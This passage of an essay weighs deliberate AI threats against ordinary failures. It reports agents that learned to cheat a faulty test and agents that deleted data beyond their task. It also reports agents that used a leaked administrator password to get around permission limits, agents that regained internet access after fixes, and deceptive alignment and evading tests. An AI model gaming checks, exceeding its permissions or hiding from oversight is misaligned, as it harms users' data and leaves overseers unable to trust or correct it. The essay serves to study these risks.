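The agents' behaviour in Vaid's experiments clearly resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. The written rule stayed the same throughout, but the agents could see that breaking it worked and that the system approved. Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so.

Tokaimura resembles this experiment more closely than Challenger does. The agents had a plain prohibition, as JCO did in its licence, whereas the Challenger engineers Vaughan studied argued over ambiguous evidence and believed they were following the rules. At JCO and in the experiment, an authority's approval of a shortcut overrode the written rule. Both also began with an ordinary fault, which was an awkward procedure at JCO and a wrong number in a test file in the experiment.

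The comparison with drift in companies fails in several ways. In a company, drift usually takes years, during which staff leave and newcomers learn the shortcut as the normal way to work. Vaid's agents changed within a round or two, and little of the habit passed to a replacement agent. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A manager can't erase what staff remember, but an operator may be able to stop the spread among agents by clearing their shared record.

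The agents may also have been learning how to cheat as much as learning that cheating was acceptable. A genuine solution could never pass the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only working example. That would explain why many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. The agents in most experiments were also copies of one model, so they were likely to react alike, whereas a human team may include someone who insists on following the rules. Finally, nothing dangerous depended on the code. The experiments show that agents can learn to ignore a rule, but they didn't measure the gradual loss of a safety margin that makes drift dangerous in a chemical plant or a shuttle programme.

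### Damage during ordinary tasks

Other experiments in 2026 studied agents that did what the user asked but broke something in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests and checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent had to add the contents of one file to another, using a script that wouldn't add them twice if someone ran it again. One agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

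The leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but in 58% of all cases they both succeeded and caused the damage. The 58% figure does not estimate how often agents do harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues adjusted each request until an agent both succeeded and caused damage, then kept the 150 best examples from 1,046. They built the tasks using weaker models, and stronger models still fell into the same traps, which is more informative than that rate.

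*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on standard tasks in software, computer use and science. The runs contained 65 unsafe actions, so at most 2.6% of runs had one. All 65 were unnecessary, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success. The count of 65 is uncertain because it relied on AI judges, which disagreed most about these rare cases.

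The same runs show why it is risky to treat an agent's mistakes as independent. In software tasks, an agent made a mistake 3% of the time after a correct step, but 40% of the time after a wrong one. An analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of two mistakes in a row at 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.1%, while the observed rates give 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2%. In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no decisive mistake because the work had gone wrong gradually.

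Gradual damage is also easy to miss in documents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the best models they tested corrupted an average of 25% of the content over 20 rounds of editing, mostly through a few severe errors that produced no warning.

The damage from such a mistake depends heavily on the barriers around the agent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small open models access to nine kinds of database, with requests such as clearing out old test data or freeing disk space. With default settings, permanent loss of protected records ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it deletes a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The rate ranged from 3% to 17% across models, so the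 choice of database mattered about as much as the choice of model. When the researchers used a script to run a fixed list of mistakes on four of the databases, each supplier's minimum recommended backup recovered every protected record.

In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had deleted only a spare copy of one table. One task contained a planted instruction of the kind an attacker might use, so the study included some adversarial input. The models were also far weaker than the best ones available.

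Kaya and colleagues also tried restricting the agents' permissions, after leaving an administrator's password in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a command. One model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Nobody had asked these agents to get around the restriction, and most were only trying to finish a routine change.

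## Arguments for giving deliberate threats more weight than their frequency

AI developers build their safety policies around biological attacks and AI systems that escape human control, though both barely appear in records of past harm. That could still be the right priority, because past frequency is a poor measure of a threat's importance if the threat is rare but enormous, adapts to defences, stays hidden until it is too late, or harms people who never accepted the risk. These are good arguments, but each also applies to some ordinary failures.

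### Severity

Suppose ordinary AI failures kill 200 people a year, one at a time. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses AI to make and release a virus that kills 10 million. The expected loss from the attack is its probability multiplied by its death toll:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

On average, the attack kills five times as many people as the ordinary failures, although most people would not see such an attack in their lifetime. Airline and laboratory records give the argument some support, since deliberate acts caused a larger share of deaths than of incidents. Attacks may also be rare partly because people work hard to prevent them.

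But the example unfairly assumes that only attacks can be catastrophic. A laboratory that uses AI to design viruses for vaccine research could let one escape. The table adds that possibility, with the same toll of 10 million.

| Yearly chance of a deliberate catastrophe | Yearly chance of an accidental catastrophe | Expected deaths a year from deliberate acts | Expected deaths a year from ordinary failures |
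|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The answer depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure. Five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the yearly chance of one were 1 in 100, and 99.95% likely if it were 1 in 10,000, so a few years without a catastrophe give little evidence about which rate is correct.

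Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor say AI catastrophes offer neither similar past events nor a precise model. If they are right, nobody can show either that deliberate catastrophes make up most of the total risk or that they are negligible.

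Even a correct total wouldn't be enough to decide how to spend money. If the next million pounds could cut either the 1,000 expected deaths by 1% or the 200 by 10%, it would save 10 lives a year in the first case and 20 in the second.

### Adaptation

An attacker may read a safety analysis and change plans, but the analysis has no effect on when a pump will fail. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticised a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so attacks are no different in this respect from natural hazards or engineering faults. Brown and Cox replied that an attack depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood.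 An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because they are probably well defended, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. The middle attack would then become the most likely, making the ranking wrong.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the toll there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the toll at either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would expect plan B and put everything into stopping it.

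Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. Plan B has a 60% chance of working, and if it wouldn't work, the attacker switches to plan A.

| Defence | Expected lives saved if the attacker uses B | Expected lives saved if the attacker switches to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 | 0 | 540,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 | 576,000 |

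If the attacker could learn little in advance, protecting B would be better, by 540,000 to 480,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which no record of past failures shows.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives a more general result from a simple mathematical model. A defender should concentrate resources where they have the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an intelligent opponent.

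The Hugging Face break-in supports the adaptation argument, since the agents regained access to the internet within about two days of OpenAI's repairs. A barrier's failure rate in normal use would have been a poor guide to how long it could contain them. But the argument doesn't justify limiting a threat model to a few vivid attacks. The weakest point may be a forgotten password or an alert that nobody reads, so an analyst who takes attackers seriously has to look for those too.

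People with no hostile intent also find ways around weak barriers. The workers at Tokaimura avoided the safe storage columns because another tank was easier to use, so the plant's earlier record was a poor guide to its later risk. However, staff usually stop looking for shortcuts once a job is convenient enough, while a determined attacker keeps trying until something works.

### Correction

Many ordinary failures are easy to see, so developers can fix them. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. But a capable misaligned system might behave well until it had enough power to resist correction, a scenario researchers call deceptive alignment. Its developer would have no small failures to learn from, and the first visible failure could be catastrophic.

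Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions that could make them fail. They judged that strong deceptive alignment early in training could make at least four of the techniques fail, including three that require few resources to use on current models: training on human ratings, training on another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on reasoning about the techniques rather than on new experiments.

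Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would trust a dangerous system with important work. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before that point. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question.

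The events of 2026 weaken the part of this argument that relies on people shutting systems down. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had not hidden the board well enough to escape notice, so the failure to stop the test was an ordinary human one.

The best reason to give misalignment extra weight is that a deceptive model might recognise a test and pass it. Some ordinary failures also stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were missing for eleven months, and some faults in nuclear plants lasted for decades. But a test will show that a filter is missing. The argument for extra weight applies only to systems that can tell when someone is testing them.

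### Who bears the harm

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that an unsafe technology can't easily make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt its users. If an AI agent saves a firm £10 million a year but its mistakes cost the firm £12 million, the firm will stop using it. If the mistakes instead cost the firm £2 million and its neighbours £10 million, the firm still gains £8 million and has a reason to continue, although the total damage is the same.

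Garfinkel worries less about accidents because everyone has some incentive to make a technology safer. That incentive is missing when a technology works exactly as its users want but harms outsiders. Attacks usually harm outsiders, so the attacker lacks this reason to stop.

This argument separates harms by who suffers them, but many ordinary failures also hurt outsiders. Uber's car killed a pedestrian, and the vaccine factory in Lanzhou infected its neighbours. Competition can also make users accept high risks. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air to be ready for war. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had an interest in reducing the danger but little power to do so. Garfinkel accepts that such cases exist but considers weapons of mass destruction unusual, because their owners value them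 enough to run exceptional risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies in industries such as mining and aviation stopped competing to cut corners on safety once regulators made them pay for harm to outsiders. They also think poor safety contributed to the failure of Uber's and Cruise's self-driving businesses. They admit that social media has gone differently, partly because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. Harm from AI agents that act across the internet may also be hard to trace, since a victim may not know whose agent caused it.

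### Resilience to accidents and attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments prepare for many kinds of failure without first deciding which is most dangerous. Their approach, which they call resilience, means acting in advance to make harm from shocks less likely and less severe, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI.

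They call some of these policies "no regret" because the policies should help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Limiting the damage is a good answer to uncertainty about probabilities, but it works best for disasters that leave time to recover. If a catastrophe could be final, preventing it matters much more. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't support the claim that AI accidents are the bigger catastrophic danger. They expect market pressure, with regulation where that falls short, to deal with most accidents. They worry most about slower social damage, such as inequality and the decline of a free press.

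### Catastrophe from smaller harms

Another reply is that a catastrophe can develop gradually, without a single dramatic event to start it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, the usual sudden kind, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions over time until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. For instance, a software fault might spread to connected systems and cause failures that make one another worse.

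Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard to know what is true, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave society fragile.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will be much worse together than separately, and the total will be catastrophic. For example, a blackout would be deadlier if false messages were also sending patients to hospitals without power. Bales includes accidents among these harms. An AI system could make fewer errors than the people it replaced but cause larger accidents, because many services depend on it.

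If this is right, ordinary failures are more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than their individual damage suggests, and the chance of an accidental catastrophe in the severity table would rise. But Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible, and the last of the three claims is the hardest to support. Unrelated failures usually happen at different times and places, which gives people a chance to repair the damage from one before the next occurs. Extinction or permanent collapse would require damage that spreads faster than people can respond.

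Accumulative scenarios involve deliberate threats as well as ordinary failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile people. They consider this kind of gradual harm extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### How routine lapses help attackers

A third reply accepts that deliberate threats matter most, but argues that ordinary failures often decide whether they succeed. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, at random times, against three independent barriers. An attempt succeeds only if all three are down. If each barrier is down 5% of the time, the expected number of successes is

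10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125 a year

or one every 800 years. If poor upkeep leaves each barrier down 20% of the time, it is

10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year

or one every 12.5 years. Each barrier is down four times as often, but attacks succeed 64 times as often. Nothing about the attackers has changed.

The danger is greater when barriers fail together. Suppose each of the three barriers is still down 5% of the time, but a bad software update disables all three for 1% of the time.

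| Downtime of each barrier | How the barriers fail | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Independently | 0.00125 |
| 20% | Independently | 0.08 |
| 5% | All three together for 1% of the time, otherwise independently | About 0.1 |
| 5% | Always together | 0.5 |

The shared update makes success about 80 times as likely, although each barrier's record looks unchanged. Maintaining the individual barriers better would then barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the update. Training techniques can also fail together. Dung and Mai find that the three cheap ones share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three may add much less protection than it seems to.

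Attackers who can watch the barriers make lapses more dangerous still. Three independent barriers that are each down 5% of the time are all down at once for only about an hour a year. Ten random attempts will almost certainly miss that hour, but an attacker who is watching can wait for it. If each barrier is down 20% of the time, all three are down for about 70 hours a year.

An ordinary mistake might even turn a model into an adversary. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it behave badly in many other areas. They note that developers could produce these conditions by accident.

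The calculation assumes that a working barrier always holds, which is too optimistic against a very capable opponent. If it could get past each working barrier half the time, ten attempts would produce about 1.4 successes a year with 5% downtime and 2.2 with 20%. Upkeep would still help, but attacks would succeed only about 1.5 times as often at the higher downtime, rather than 64 times. Keeping barriers running may be the most useful thing a developer can do against today's attackers, but stronger barriers or a better-behaved model would matter more against a much more capable AI system.

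### Disagreements over facts and values

Several of these disputes are about facts: how likely each kind of catastrophe is, whether tests can catch a deceptive model, and how soon AI will be powerful enough for its deception to be catastrophic. Evidence about deception is growing, but the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe may never be measurable. Developers could already measure how often their safeguards are down and how often several fail at once.

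Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Some people think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved because it would also prevent all future lives, while others give those possible lives little weight. People also differ on whether to reduce the average loss or guard against the worst case. Brown and Cox recommend the latter when the defender doesn't know what an attacker may have learned. Another dispute is about when a state may restrict people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it shouldn't do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they could object to licences for AI models even if the risk were fairly high.

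Both sides still support much of the same work. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. They agreed on independent audits, whistleblower protection, public information about safety incidents, and more government expertise. They also agreed that developers need controls that work even when a model is misaligned, and that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. Much of this would help with careless operators as well as hostile models.

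Their interests also overlap in critical infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than people can protect against the risks. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, because the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

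The two sides disagree much more about who should have access to powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models because they fear that dependence on a few companies would create single points of failure. They acknowledge that this approach could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control, if anyone ever builds one.
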